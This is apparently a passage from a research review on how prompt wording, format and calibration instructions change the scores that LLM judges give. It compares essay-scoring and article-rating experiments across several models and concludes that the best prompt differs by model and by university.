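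Some instructions that look like formatting details act as scoring rules. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools, reports that removing an instruction to "default to 1.0" could shift agreement by one to five percentage points. With one pairing of judge and agent, changing the prompt format moved agreement by more than five points, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6 points. A second pairing didn't confirm that format generally has such a large effect, and on hard tasks the direction of the effect depended on the pairing.

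Pure rewording has a smaller effect, though not always a negligible one. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two instructions that meant the same thing. It compared each judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings with its agreement when an identical prompt was repeated, so that run-to-run variation didn't count as an effect of wording. Some of the difference in Yagubyan's comparison of two templates may have been such variation. In *JudgeSense*, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but by enough to matter in practice on only two.

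The 58 prompts for rating articles are the clearest evidence that wording can affect how closely a judge's scores agree with human ratings, as well as the verdicts it gives, at least when the judge gives nearly everything the same score.

### Whether a good prompt suits another model

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. They built 27 prompts by combining three choices, each with three options:

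- **Criteria:** no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **Calibration:** nothing, the usual spread of grades, or the spread plus a warning that language models bunch marks in the middle.
- **Scoring strategy:** a direct mark, separate assessments of three qualities before the mark, or a choice of grade band with arguments for and against it.

The choice that mattered most differed by model. For Gemini, the criteria explained 57% of the differences in error between prompts. For GPT, the scoring strategy explained 35%, and for Claude, strategy explained 32% and calibration 24%. These percentages don't measure how large the differences between prompts were. At the level of individual essays, the prompt explained only 2.0% of the variation for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT. A small shift that affects every essay in the same direction can still matter to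 a university.

Corsi and colleagues put the gap between the best and worst set-ups at four to five marks of root mean squared error:

| University | Best set-up | Worst set-up | Giving every essay the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

In every row the best and worst set-ups use different models, so the gap between them isn't the effect of the prompt alone. Comparing the extremes of 81 combinations on about 50 essays per university also exaggerates the gap, as Corsi and colleagues acknowledge. The worst prompts are less accurate than giving everyone the average mark, but severity alone can cause this, so it isn't enough to support their claim that these prompts destroy information about quality.

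The evidence that the models need different prompts is suggestive at best. The criteria had a significant effect for Gemini and not for the other two models, but this doesn't show that the effects differ. The intervals are also wide, from 29% to 78% for Gemini's 57% and from 8% to 60% for GPT's 35%.

Among the 58 article-rating prompts, those that worked best for Gemma 3 tended to work worst for GPT-4.1-mini, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two models' results. Mentioning the title and abstract hurt Gemma 3 and helped GPT-4.1-mini, while inviting fractional scores did the opposite. For the other pairs of models, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.52. Some of these may be low because Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 each did about equally well with every prompt, so the differences between prompts were mostly noise.

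Mehrabi and colleagues also found that translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The rise is measured from Gemma 3's unusually low zero-shot scores, so translation may explain little of it. The two Qwen models, by contrast, responded similarly to the strategies, with a correlation of 0.82 between their average scores. A prompt may therefore carry over better between models of the same family, although one pair is weak evidence.

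Anyone who switches to another judge model should therefore compare the candidate prompts again, using a paired test on answers that people have already marked. For a new course or university, the answers should come from that course or university, because the best set-up in Corsi and colleagues' experiment differed between universities even when the model was the same. At universities A and C, Gemini did best with direct scoring and a warning about bunched marks, but the best prompt included the full rubric at A and no rubric at C.
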